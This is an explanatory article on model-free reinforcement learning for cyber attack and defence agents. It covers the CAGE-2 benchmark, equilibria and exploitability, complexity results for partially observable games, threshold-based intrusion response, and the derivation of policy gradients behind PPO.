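# Model-free reinforcement learning for attack and defence policies

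## Attackers, defenders and learning by trial

Model-free reinforcement learning produces a decision rule, called a policy, by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well, without using a model of how its surroundings behave. Computer security researchers apply the method to both sides of a network intrusion. The attacker, often called the red agent, learns to move from machine to machine towards something valuable, while the defender, often called the blue agent, learns to detect the attacker and evict it. Each agent's policy is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent has seen so far and gives a probability for each available action.

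The main appeal of a learned defence policy is speed. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an intrusion crosses machines in minutes, the alerts are mostly noise, and every countermeasure has a downside whether or not the attacker was ever on the machine. Many organisations already automate part of the response with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears. A learned policy would replace these rules. As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no such policy in production. Nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network, so the evidence that a learned policy could work comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds, and its value depends a good deal on what the simulators contain.

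### The CAGE-2 scenario

CAGE-2, the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge, is the most popular of the public benchmarks according to Le and Stadler (2025), who count more than 35 methods for it in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*. The challenge's organisers, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), describe a small factory network in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. It has three subnets, which are groups of machines with firewalls between them. The user subnet holds non-critical machines. The enterprise subnet holds the servers that support them and the machine from which the defender works. The operational subnet runs the factory and contains the critical server that the attacker is after. The reported number of hosts varies. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) count 13 in *SoK*, a review of the field's methodological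 pitfalls, while Le and Stadler's model has 11.

The attacker starts with root access (full administrative control) on one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine. To spread, it repeats a cycle of discovering the machines on a subnet, scanning one for running services, exploiting a weakness in a service, and escalating its access to root. On the operational server, it can also use the Impact action, which disrupts the factory's work. An exploit usually gives only limited access, with a small chance of immediate root access. Escalation always succeeds if the attacker still has access to the machine. In Le and Stadler's model, the defender moves before the attacker in each step, so it gets exactly one move between an exploit and an immediate escalation.

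The attackers in CAGE-2 are hand-written scripts that do not learn. The two main ones are B-line and Meander. B-line has prior knowledge of the network and heads for the operational server in as few steps as it can. Meander has no such knowledge. It explores one subnet at a time and tries to gain root on every machine there before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, and is used to test whether a defender can tell that no attack is under way. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) reports that other researchers have since added another such script, which starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps.

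The defender sees only four bits per machine, 52 in total, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the scenario description also includes ordinary users who set off false alerts. Detection is also a matter of chance. In Le and Stadler's model, if the alarms fail to detect that a machine has been exploited, it looks the same as one the attacker only scanned.

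The defender can monitor the whole network or analyse one machine closely. It can place eight kinds of decoy, which are fake services that waste the attacker's exploits. It can also remove malicious software, but this works only while the attacker lacks root access. Restoring the machine to a clean state works even against an attacker with root, but it disrupts whatever the machine was doing and wipes its decoys. Eleven of these actions, counting each kind of decoy separately, must target one of 13 machines. Monitoring and doing nothing need no target, so the total is the 145 actions that Kiely and colleagues report.

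### State, observation, action, reward

In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* is the full truth about the network at one moment: how far the attacker has got on each machine, which services and decoys are running, and what the attacker knows about them. An *observation* is the part of the state that a player sees. Because the players here don't see the full state, the problem has partial observability, and a single observation is a poor basis for a decision. An alert on a machine the defender has just restored means something different from an alert on one left untouched for twenty steps. A policy therefore needs a memory or running summary of what came before.

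An *action* is one of the moves listed above. A *reward* is the number a player receives after each step, and for the CAGE-2 defender Kiely and colleagues give it as

R = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − r − 10 × i

where h is the number of user machines on which the attacker has root, s the number of servers, r is 1 if the defender has just used Restore, and i is 1 if the attacker has just succeeded with Impact on the operational server. The "− 1" forgives the machine that the attacker holds from the start. Suppose the attacker has root on three user machines and one server, and the defender restores something: the step costs 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points. The best possible score is zero.

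The reward weights reflect a judgement about what matters. A Restore carries the same penalty as one step with a server in the attacker's hands, so restoring a server makes up for its penalty almost immediately. Restoring a user machine takes ten steps to break even, unless the attacker would have used that machine to reach something more valuable. Removing malware carries no penalty but fails if the attacker has root access. A defender that maximises this reward therefore has strong reason to catch intrusions early and some reason to leave a compromised user machine alone. Different weights would make a different policy the right one, even with the same network and attacker.

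An *episode* is one complete play of the scenario, which lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps in the CAGE-2 evaluation. The learner tries to maximise the expected total reward over an episode. A *policy* π(a | h) gives the probability of taking action a given the history h of what the player has seen and done.

A problem with two players can be modelled as a partially observable stochastic game. The game consists of the players, the states, each player's actions, observations and rewards, and a transition function T, which gives the probability of the next state and observations for every current state and pair of actions. If the attacker follows a fixed script, its moves can be treated as part of the randomness in T. The defender then faces a one-player problem, called a partially observable Markov decision process, which is how Le and Stadler treat CAGE-2.

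### Learning without a model

The "model" in "model-free" is T together with the rule for rewards. A model-based method has these probabilities, or estimates them from experience, and uses them to work out the consequences of an action before taking it. A model-free method plays without having or estimating them, records what happens, and adjusts its play accordingly.

An early example shows how little machinery this needs. Elderman, Pater and colleagues, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in a Cyber Security Simulation*, a conference paper of 2017, set an attacker and a defender against each other on a network of four nodes, with 100 points for the winner of each game and −100 for the loser. One of their learners keeps a table of estimates, Q, for each action in each situation. After a game with result R it corrects every entry that it used:

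new Q = old Q + α × (R − old Q)

The learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1 and an estimate that starts at 0, a win raises the estimate to 10, a second win raises it to 19, and a loss then lowers it to 7.1. One version of the learner chooses actions with higher estimates more often in later games. The rule doesn't use the probability that an attack gets through or that the defender notices it, but those probabilities affect the results, which shape the estimates over many games.

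A table of this kind does not work for a computer network with many possible states, because almost every situation would be new. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so that experience in one situation carries over to similar ones. Proximal policy optimisation, used to train many CAGE-2 defenders, directly adjusts the probabilities that the neural network assigns to actions.

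A model-free learner still needs an environment to play against, usually a simulator. The simulator's code contains the transition probabilities, but the learner never reads them. The learner also needs a lot of practice. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, found that their defenders needed at least 300,000 time steps before they consistently learned to keep enough of the network running. At one action a minute, that would be about 208 days of uninterrupted attack. An emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines, is closer to a real network but slow. Kunz and colleagues cite one in which a single training run on a fairly small network took several days. Most researchers settle for a simulation, which computes the effect of each action from rules.

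Researchers spent much of the field's early history building these environments. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, where computers attacked and defended one another without human help, but *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) points out that machine learning was almost absent from it. Elderman and colleagues' two learning agents followed a year later. Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, then trained both sides by self-play, in which each learns by playing against the other, and got effective strategies on a simple infrastructure. General-purpose simulators followed in 2021, including Microsoft's CyberBattleSim and CybORG from Australia's defence science agency. CyberBattleSim came with a learning attacker but no learning defender. Kunz and colleagues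 added one, as did Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, who found that the training method that produced the best attackers there did not produce the best defenders.

CybORG became the basis of the CAGE challenges, which are organised by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a partnership of the UK, the USA, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to its *Call for Submissions* (2022), TTCP hoped to attract AI researchers from outside security by building the security knowledge into the simulator. The first challenge appeared in August 2021. CAGE-2 followed in April 2022 with the same network layout and more actions for both sides, and drew eighteen submissions. The third, released that September, was about a network of drones. The fourth, released in February 2024, divides the defence among five agents, randomises the number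 of machines, and penalises the defenders when simulated users cannot do their work, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A defender's score against B-line measures its performance only against that attacker. Game theory addresses how well the defender would do against an opponent that adapts, and a game with two machines is enough to show why the difference matters.

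Host A is worth 2 and host B is worth 1. The attacker picks one to attack and the defender picks one to guard, neither knowing the other's choice. If the attacker picks the unguarded host it gains that host's value, and the defender loses the same amount. Otherwise nothing happens. The attacker's gains are:

| | Attacker picks A | Attacker picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards B | 2 | 0 |

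A predictable defender does badly. One that always guards A loses 1 every time to an attacker that chooses B, and one that always guards B loses 2 every time to an attacker that chooses A. The defender therefore has to randomise. If it guards A with probability p, an attack on A gains 2 × (1 − p) on average and an attack on B gains p. The attacker will choose the larger gain, so the defender does best to make them equal. Solving 2 − 2p = p gives p = 2/3, and either attack then gains 2/3 on average.

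The attacker can reason in the same way. If it attacks A with probability q, the defender loses on average 1 − q when guarding A and 2q when guarding B. These losses are equal at q = 1/3, where each is again 2/3. The attacker attacks the less valuable host twice as often as the other because the defender usually guards the more valuable one.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A *best response* is a policy that earns the most possible against a given opponent policy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone; here it is p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. The *value* of the game is what the attacker gets at equilibrium, here 2/3. The *exploitability* of a policy is how much a worst-case opponent gains over that value. A defender that guards each host half the time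 concedes 1 to an attacker that always picks A, so its exploitability is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Against the equilibrium attacker, this half-and-half defender loses 2/3 on average, exactly what the equilibrium defender loses, so the test reveals no weakness. A policy can do well against one opponent, even a very strong one, and still be exploitable.

Training against a script can also make a defender exploitable. If the attacker always picks A, trial and error will lead the defender to guard A every time. This is a best response to the script and loses nothing to it, but it loses 1 per game to any attacker that switches to B, which makes it as exploitable as the half-and-half defender. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in poker, likewise notes that a best response can be highly exploitable if the assumption about the opponent is wrong.

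### When the defender pays for downtime

The two-host game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss. Elderman and colleagues' game was also zero-sum, since the winner gained 100 points and the loser lost 100. In a *general-sum* game the two payoffs need not cancel. Network defence tends to be general-sum because defending a machine often means interrupting it, which harms the defender but may not benefit the attacker.

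Suppose that guarding A slows it down, which adds a loss of 1/2 for the defender alone. The attacker's gains have not changed, so the defender must still guard A with probability 2/3 to keep the attacker from preferring one host. The defender now loses 1/2 + (1 − q) on average when it guards A and 2q when it guards B. These are equal at q = 1/2. Surprisingly, the defender's added loss changes the attacker's behaviour but not the defender's. At equilibrium the attacker gains 2/3 and the defender loses 1, and the difference is the average loss from the slowdown.

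Counting the defender's downtime as the attacker's gain could make the game zero-sum again. In a single round this is harmless, because the attacker's choice doesn't affect whether the defender has downtime. Over many steps, however, an attacker can set off alerts that lead the defender to restore healthy machines. If it gained from downtime, it would learn to raise false alarms just to cause it, unlike an attacker that gains only by reaching the server.

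Researchers handle this in different ways. Kunz and colleagues gave their defender the negative of the attacker's last reward, a zero-sum rule, and then added a penalty of 5,000 points for letting network availability fall below 60%. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, treat the game as general-sum from the outset, arguing that the two players value the same outcome differently. A general-sum game has no single value to compare against, so they measure the exploitability of a pair of policies as the most that either player could gain by changing its own. Unlike the 2 and the 1 of the guarding game, the payoffs in this calculation have no formula, so Lanier and colleagues must estimate each one by running the simulator many times with both policies in place.

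## Why the exact game cannot be solved

An exact solution of the game between attacker and defender would be a Nash equilibrium calculated from the rules. In the guarding game with two hosts, a few lines of algebra were enough to find it. A scenario like CAGE-2 has far too many situations to work through, and there are good reasons from complexity theory not to expect a general shortcut.

### The contest as a formal game

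In symbols, the partially observable stochastic game between an attacker A and a defender D has these parts:

- S is the set of states. In the CAGE-2 model that Le and Stadler built, a state combines the access status, the running services and the last-scanned services of every host.
- b₁ gives the probability of each starting state. In the CAGE-2 model every episode starts from the same one.
- A_D and A_A are the players' actions.
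- O_D and O_A are their observations.
- T(s′, o_D, o_A | s, a_D, a_A) is the probability that state s and the actions a_D and a_A lead to state s′ and the observations o_D and o_A.
- R_D and R_A are their rewards for a state and a pair of actions.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.

In the CAGE-2 model, the attacker's access to a host has seven possible values. The host may be unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, exploited with limited rights, exploited with administrator rights, fully under the attacker's control, or out of service.

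Suppose the attacker has scanned a server and tries to exploit one of the services it found. If the service is a decoy, the exploit fails and the server's status stays at "scanned". If the service is real and vulnerable, the status changes to one of the exploited values. An alarm may go off. Because the attacker picks from the services in its last scan, a decoy that the defender sets up afterwards has no effect until the attacker scans again. The outcome therefore depends on what the attacker knows as well as what is running, so the state has to contain both.

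Write J_D and J_A for the players' expected total rewards. The policies π_D and π_A form a Nash equilibrium if

J_D(π_D, π_A) ≥ J_D(π′_D, π_A) for every other defender policy π′_D, and

J_A(π_D, π_A) ≥ J_A(π_D, π′_A) for every other attacker policy π′_A.

Checking one of these lines means solving a one-player problem under partial observability. With the attacker's policy fixed, the defender can compress its history into a *belief*, which is a probability for every state, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The update depends on the attacker's policy. For example, an ambiguous signal is stronger evidence of a compromise if this attacker usually exploits a host right after scanning it. The attacker's best policy in turn depends on how the defender will react, so an exact solution has to compute the defender's beliefs and the attacker's policy together.

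### Counting states and histories

Le and Stadler put the number of states in their model at about 10^39. Each of the 11 hosts has one of 7 access values, which gives 7^11 combinations, or about 2 billion, few enough to store on a laptop. The combinations of running and scanned services multiply this number to reach the total. An exact belief assigns a probability to every state, and the computation needed to update it grows with the square of the number of states. Le and Stadler instead estimate the belief from a sample of simulated states.

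The defender's view is much coarser. Le and Stadler reduce it to one of six signals per host: never scanned, just scanned, alarm, root access found, malware just removed, or nothing detected. That still allows 6^11, or about 360 million, possible observations in a single step.

Thirty such observations in a row give up to 10^257 sequences. Most of them could never occur, because the attacker acts on one host or subnet at a time and most signals stay the same. But even far fewer sequences would make an exact solution infeasible. If each of the 145 actions in the CAGE-2 simulator could lead to only two different observations, the defender would have 290 possible histories after one step, 84,100 after two, more than 24 million after three and about 7 × 10^73 after thirty.

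The number of policies grows faster still, since a policy needs an entry for every history. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works this out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* for a toy problem with two actions and two observations. There are 64 histories of three steps and about a million of ten steps. The three-step problem has about 2 million policies that never randomise. For ten steps, the number of such policies has more than 105,000 digits.

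### What the complexity theorems rule out

A problem with many possibilities is not necessarily hard, because an algorithm may not need to list them all. Complexity theory studies how the work required to solve a problem grows with the length of its description, which here means the written-out tables for T and the rewards. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

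The theorems below place problems in a handful of classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast algorithm.
- NP contains those where a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution.
- PSPACE contains those that need only a modest amount of memory, however long they take.
- NEXP contains those where checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from NEXP, but not that it differs from NP or PSPACE, although nearly all of them expect that it does.

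A fast algorithm can decide whether a single player that sees the full state has a policy with an expected total reward of at least K over a fixed number of steps. When the player cannot see the full state, this problem is PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) credits this result to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis and states it for horizons shorter than the number of states. The result applies to a defender facing a scripted attacker, and therefore to finding a best response in the two-player game. It rules out a fast algorithm only if P and PSPACE differ.

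General-sum games, such as those in which the defender pays for downtime, are hard for another reason. Garrido-Merchán notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when there are only two players, each chooses once and nothing is hidden. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, but the proof that it exists gives no fast way to find it. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows that the problem is also in PPAD for games with many steps, if later rewards count for less and each player's policy depends only on the current state. It remains PPAD-hard when at most one player can act in each state. These results also rest on the unproved assumption that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm.

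Approximate solutions are also hard to find in general. *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (2014) cites a 2003 result by Rabinovich that finding even near-optimal solutions of partially observable stochastic games is NP-hard.

The hardness results for teams do not depend on an unproved assumption. Bernstein and colleagues consider two or more agents that share a reward but act on separate observations, again over fewer steps than there are states. Deciding whether such a team can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

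The proof turns an old puzzle into a game. The puzzle is whether a given set of square tiles can cover an n-by-n grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the game, the environment picks two positions at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its own position without knowing the other's. The team loses a point if the answers conflict, for example if both agents had the same position but named different tiles. The agents can be certain of losing nothing only if they both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. A position takes few bits to describe, so the rules of the game are short, but the tiling is exponentially longer.

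The five defending agents of the fourth CAGE challenge form a team of this general kind. According to Garrido-Merchán, the problem drops to NP-complete if each agent fully sees its own part of the system and the agents affect one another only through the shared reward. Network defenders don't meet these conditions, since an attacker that gets past one defender can move on to the machines another guards.

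Competition between teams is harder still. *Competition adds complexity*, by Goldsmith and Mundhenk, shows that deciding whether one team has a strategy with positive expected reward is complete for NEXP^NP, the class NEXP with free answers to NP problems. This class contains NEXP, so a fast algorithm is impossible here too. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Allen, reaches the same class for competing teams of any size under one particular definition of rational competition. Hammar's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, cites Goldsmith and Mundhenk and gives NEXP^NP as the complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium in partially observable stochastic games generally, but their theorem is about teams and does not automatically apply to one attacker against one defender.

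If the contest has no last step, planning under partial observability is undecidable under several ways of adding up rewards, which means that no algorithm, however slow, gives the right answer in every case. Bernstein and colleagues cite a proof of this by Madani, Hanks and Condon. Garrido-Merchán adds that approximation is also undecidable when later rewards are not discounted. Discounting makes approximation possible because rewards in the distant future then hardly count. Undecidability doesn't affect a CAGE-2 episode, which ends after at most 100 steps, but a defender on permanent duty is closer to the undecidable case.

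All of these theorems concern the worst case. They show that some games in each class are hard, and the games in the proofs can be as artificial as the tiling game, so a particular network game might have a structure that makes it easy. However, the theorems measure difficulty relative to the size of the written-out tables. For CAGE-2 those tables would have at least 10^39 rows, too many for even a polynomial-time algorithm to read.

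### The exception for two-player zero-sum games

A contest between one attacker and one defender avoids the worst of these results if it is zero-sum and both players have *perfect recall*, meaning that they remember everything they have seen and done. Such a game can be written as a tree with a branch for every move and chance event. *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* credits Koller (1994) with an efficient algorithm for two-player games in this form.

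The standard approach uses linear programming, a fast method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The program has one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves, given what that player has seen, rather than one for each complete policy, so its size grows with the size of the tree. In the ten-step toy problem, this reduces the number of variables from a 105,000-digit number to something on the order of a million.

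The tree grows exponentially with the horizon. Even with only two observations per action, a thirty-step tree for CAGE-2 would need at least 7 × 10^73 branches. The method works for short games with few moves. It also requires a zero-sum game, and a defender's downtime can make the game non-zero-sum.

### Rules that exist only as simulator code

Exact methods also need T and the rewards written out explicitly. Le and Stadler wrote them out for CAGE-2 by studying the documentation and source code and running experiments. Without such a model, researchers have to estimate payoffs from simulator runs, as Lanier and colleagues do, and the estimates are noisy.

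When Le and Stadler ran one trained defender against Meander for 100 episodes of 100 steps, the total reward had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The standard error of the average was therefore about 0.4. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so reducing it to 0.04 would take 10,000 episodes. Testing all 100 pairs of ten attacker and ten defender policies that precisely would take a million episodes, and an eleventh policy on each side would add 21 more pairs.

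Lanier and colleagues cite a theorem that bounds the effect of these errors. If every estimated payoff in the table is within τ of its true value, then at an equilibrium of the estimated table, neither player can gain more than 2τ in true payoff by switching to another policy. This guarantee covers only the policies in the table, so an attacker policy that nobody has trained yet could still do much better.

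### Intrusion response as a question of timing

Modelling much less of the network can make the game small enough to analyse. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), Hammar and Stadler leave out the individual machines and ask only when each player should act. Their *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) contains an earlier version of the idea.

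The game has three states: no intrusion, intrusion in progress, and game over. In each step both players choose between "stop" and "continue", terms from optimal stopping theory, which studies when best to act. The attacker has two stops, one to start the intrusion and one to end it. The defender has seven stops, each a countermeasure, and must use them in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway through which both customers and attackers reach the servers.

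Write l for the number of countermeasures the defender has left. In each step of an intrusion, the intrusion fails with probability 1/(2l), which rises from 1 in 14 at the start to 1 in 2 when only the gateway block remains. Blocking the gateway ends the game. The defender's rewards are:

- 20/l for a countermeasure during an intrusion that the attacker continues
- −2/l for a countermeasure when there is no intrusion
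- −1 for each step in which an intrusion continues and the defender does nothing
- 0 otherwise

A needless countermeasure thus loses the defender about 0.3 points if it is the first and 2 points if it is the gateway block. The game is zero-sum, so disruption counts as a gain for the attacker. But the attacker cannot exploit this with false alarms, because it cannot set off alerts without starting an intrusion.

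At each step, the defender sees one number, the priority-weighted total of alerts from an intrusion detection system. The attacker also sees this number, the true state and everything the defender has done. Few real attackers would know so much, but Hammar and Stadler chose this assumption so that the defender prepares for the worst. It also simplifies the mathematics, because the attacker knows what the defender has seen and can compute the defender's belief.

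Before the game ends, it can be in only two states, so the belief is a single number b, the probability that an intrusion is in progress. Suppose b is 0.2 after allowing for the chance that the attacker has just started. The defender then sees an alert total that is three times as likely during an intrusion as without one. The odds of an intrusion go from 1:4 to 3:4, so b rises to 3/7, or about 0.43.

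### Thresholds in place of policies

Hammar and Stadler prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, in general one in which the players randomise. They also prove that best responses have a simple form. Against any attacker policy, the defender has a best response that acts exactly when b is at or above a threshold α_l, with

α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α₇

The index is the number of countermeasures left, so the defender needs the most certainty before blocking the gateway and the least before revoking certificates.

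The proof requires that higher alert totals point more strongly to an intrusion. If a total of 500 is twice as likely with an intrusion as without one, a total of 600 must be at least twice as likely too. Otherwise, more alerts could make an intrusion seem less likely. In Hammar and Stadler's measurements, this condition held for almost all pairs of totals, so the theorem fits their data only approximately.

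The attacker also has a best response with thresholds, provided that the defender never becomes less likely to act as b rises and always acts when b is 1. These thresholds apply to the defender's probability of acting. If it is high enough, an attacker that has not started will wait, and one that has started will call off the intrusion. Finding best responses therefore requires searching over 7 numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker, instead of functions of long histories.

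Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP), learns these thresholds by playing simulated games. It is a version of fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the mixture of all the strategies the opponent has learned so far. To improve a set of thresholds, T-FP moves each one slightly up or down at random, measures the score, repeats the measurement with every move reversed, and shifts the thresholds in the better direction. During this search, the switch from waiting to acting follows a steep curve instead of a sudden jump, so a small change in a threshold changes the score only slightly.

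The thresholds come from sampled play alone, but the full method is not model-free. To update its belief, the defender needs to know the attacker's current policy and the probability of each alert total with and without an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler estimated the alert probabilities on an emulated company network with 31 devices, including application servers, a gateway and the intrusion detection system Snort. Emulated customers arrived at random, and during intrusions an attacker program ran commands picked at random from a fixed list. The measurements cover 23,000 steps of 30 seconds, or about eight days.

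### How the learned thresholds performed

Hammar and Stadler ran the training four times with different random seeds, each for 500 rounds of self-play. A run took about five hours in simulation, and the results levelled off after about 100 rounds. Exploitability, defined here as the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response, fell to small values. The true figure may be somewhat higher because these best responses were learned.

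Hammar and Stadler compared T-FP with two other algorithms in simulation. Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) follows the same general scheme but trains neural networks and does not use thresholds. T-FP converged much faster than NFSP. Heuristic Search Value Iteration (HSVI) is a dynamic programming method for games in which only one player has partial observability, and it calculates directly with the game's probabilities. HSVI brought its own error measure below 5 points within an hour, far sooner than they had expected, and they concluded that T-FP and HSVI converge similarly. The thresholds therefore gave T-FP a clear advantage over a general-purpose learner, but a method that uses the model directly could also handle a game of this size.

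The learned T-FP defender was also compared with two fixed rules for when to act. One uses a countermeasure whenever there is any alert, and the other waits until Snort has dropped 100 packets. Both did worse as the attacker learned, while the T-FP defender improved. Intrusions lasted 2 steps on average against the T-FP defender and 3 against the Snort rule. They lasted close to 0 steps against the any-alert rule, but only because it tended to use up all its countermeasures, including the gateway block, before an intrusion began. In the emulation, the T-FP defender blocked the most attacker traffic, but it also blocked slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule.

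The learned policies randomise, as the theorem suggests. In an approximate solution of the game computed with HSVI, the defender's expected reward is lowest when b is around 0.25, so timing matters to the attacker. If b were higher, the defender might use up its countermeasures before the attacker could start. When b is 1, the expected reward is zero because the attacker's best choice is to abandon the intrusion at once.

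The learned defender performed almost as well in the emulation as in the simulator. Hammar and Stadler take this as a sign that it would also work on the real network, where safety concerns kept them from testing it. The inference is weaker than it looks because the simulator's alert probabilities came from the same emulation, with the same customers and the same list of attacker commands. The agreement shows that a few alert statistics capture what matters in the emulation, but it is not evidence that the emulation resembles a real network under attack by a person. Each round of self-play also had only 5 test episodes in the emulation, compared with 500 in the simulator.

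### What the small game leaves out

The attacker in this game can adapt only its timing. Once the intrusion starts, the attacker runs random commands and cannot choose a target, change its route or respond to what the defender has blocked. The defender cannot choose between countermeasures or apply one to a single machine. The alerts depend on whether there is an intrusion, not on how far it has got, so a first scan and the loss of the most valuable server look the same to the defender. The game therefore leaves out most of the decisions that make CAGE-2 difficult.

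The problem of size quickly returns when they are added back. Hammar and Stadler point to an earlier intrusion-response game with more states, for which optimal defender strategies could not be computed. The model had to be replaced with a smaller one in which nothing is hidden. In 2023, Hammar and Stadler planned to give both players a choice of actions and to find policies that carry over to other network layouts.

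Hammar's thesis lists the work that followed. A 2023 paper breaks the response problem for a larger network into smaller parts. Two 2024 papers deal with systems that keep running while some of their machines are compromised, and with a defender that revises its assumptions about the opponent during play. Another 2024 paper addresses CAGE-2 with a causal model and a tree search that plans during the episode. Le and Stadler's 2025 model uses a scripted attacker, and they leave the game between two adaptive players to future work.

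## How proximal policy optimisation learns without a model

Exact methods need the transition function T, which for CAGE-2 means a table with at least 10^39 rows. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does not use T. It needs only a record of what the learner saw, what it did, how likely it was to choose that action, and what reward followed. Unlike exact methods, however, PPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

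### Why the unknown probabilities drop out

PPO is a policy-gradient method. The policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, called its parameters (θ). A policy-gradient method estimates how much the expected total reward would change if each parameter changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and moving the parameters a small step in its direction raises the expected reward.

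The gradient can be estimated without knowing T. Changing the defender's policy changes the probability of every possible episode, which also depends on the network's rules, the alarms and the attacker. *Recurrent policy gradients* (Wierstra, Förster and colleagues, 2010) shows that, for a learner with hidden information, the terms for these unknown parts cancel out of the gradient.

Let e be one complete episode, with the defender as the learner. Its probability P(e) is a product of many factors, so its logarithm is a sum:

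log P(e) = log P(starting state)
+ Σ log P(next state and observations | state and both actions)
+ Σ log P(attacker's action | what the attacker has seen)
+ Σ log π_θ(defender's action | what the defender has seen)

Each Σ adds up the steps of the episode. Only the last line contains θ. The defender's parameters affect how often the network gets into a given state, but not the chance of an alarm once the state and both actions are fixed. The first three lines therefore have a derivative of zero. Writing ∇ for the derivative with respect to θ, and h_t and a_t for the defender's history and action at step t, this leaves

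∇ log P(e) = Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

The expected reward J is the sum of P(e) × R(e) over all episodes, where R(e) is the total reward in episode e. R(e) does not depend on θ, because the same events always earn the same reward. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P(e) can be replaced with P(e) × ∇ log P(e). This gives

∇J = average over episodes of [ R(e) × Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ]

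Everything inside the brackets can be computed from the record of play and the learner's own neural network. The unknown probabilities still determine how often each episode occurs, but the simulator accounts for them by producing likely episodes more often, so the learner can take the average over the episodes it plays.

The guarding game with two hosts shows this in numbers. Suppose the attacker picks each host half the time and the defender currently does the same. Let the defender have a single parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) as the probability of guarding A. At p = 1/2, raising θ increases log p at a rate of 0.5 and decreases log(1 − p) at the same rate. The four outcomes are equally likely:

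| Guarded | Attacked | Defender's reward | Rate of change of log π | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| A | B | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | A | −2 | −0.5 | +1 |
| B | B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The products in the table average 0.125. Direct calculation gives the same value. The expected reward is −1 + 0.5p, and p rises by 0.25 per unit of θ, so the gradient is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. This calculation requires the attacker's probabilities, but a defender can compute the products without them and get close to the same gradient by averaging over many rounds.

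The attacker's terms drop out only if its policy does not depend on θ. A scripted attacker may still react to the defender's moves, for example by switching to another machine after a failed exploit, because its rule for reacting stays the same. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the attacker as part of the environment. If the attacker is also learning, play from earlier rounds no longer reflects its current policy.

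The method also needs many episodes of play. Wierstra and colleagues note that the error in the estimated gradient, like the error in an estimated payoff, shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, however many parameters the policy has.

### Reducing the noise

In the guarding game, the true gradient is 0.125, but single rounds give estimates between −0.5 and 1. Estimates from long episodes are much noisier, because the formula credits every action with the reward of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. In an example from Wierstra and colleagues, every episode earns exactly 1, so there is nothing to learn, but the variance of the estimate still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

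One way to reduce the variance is to count only the rewards that come after an action, since the action cannot have influenced earlier ones. Another is to subtract a baseline, which is a prediction of the reward, and credit the action only with the difference. In the guarding game, the average reward is −0.75. Subtracting it changes the four products to 0.375, −0.125, 0.625 and −0.375. Their average is still 0.125, but their variance falls from about 0.30 to 0.16. A baseline doesn't bias the gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the action, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1 and the changes in log π therefore average to zero.

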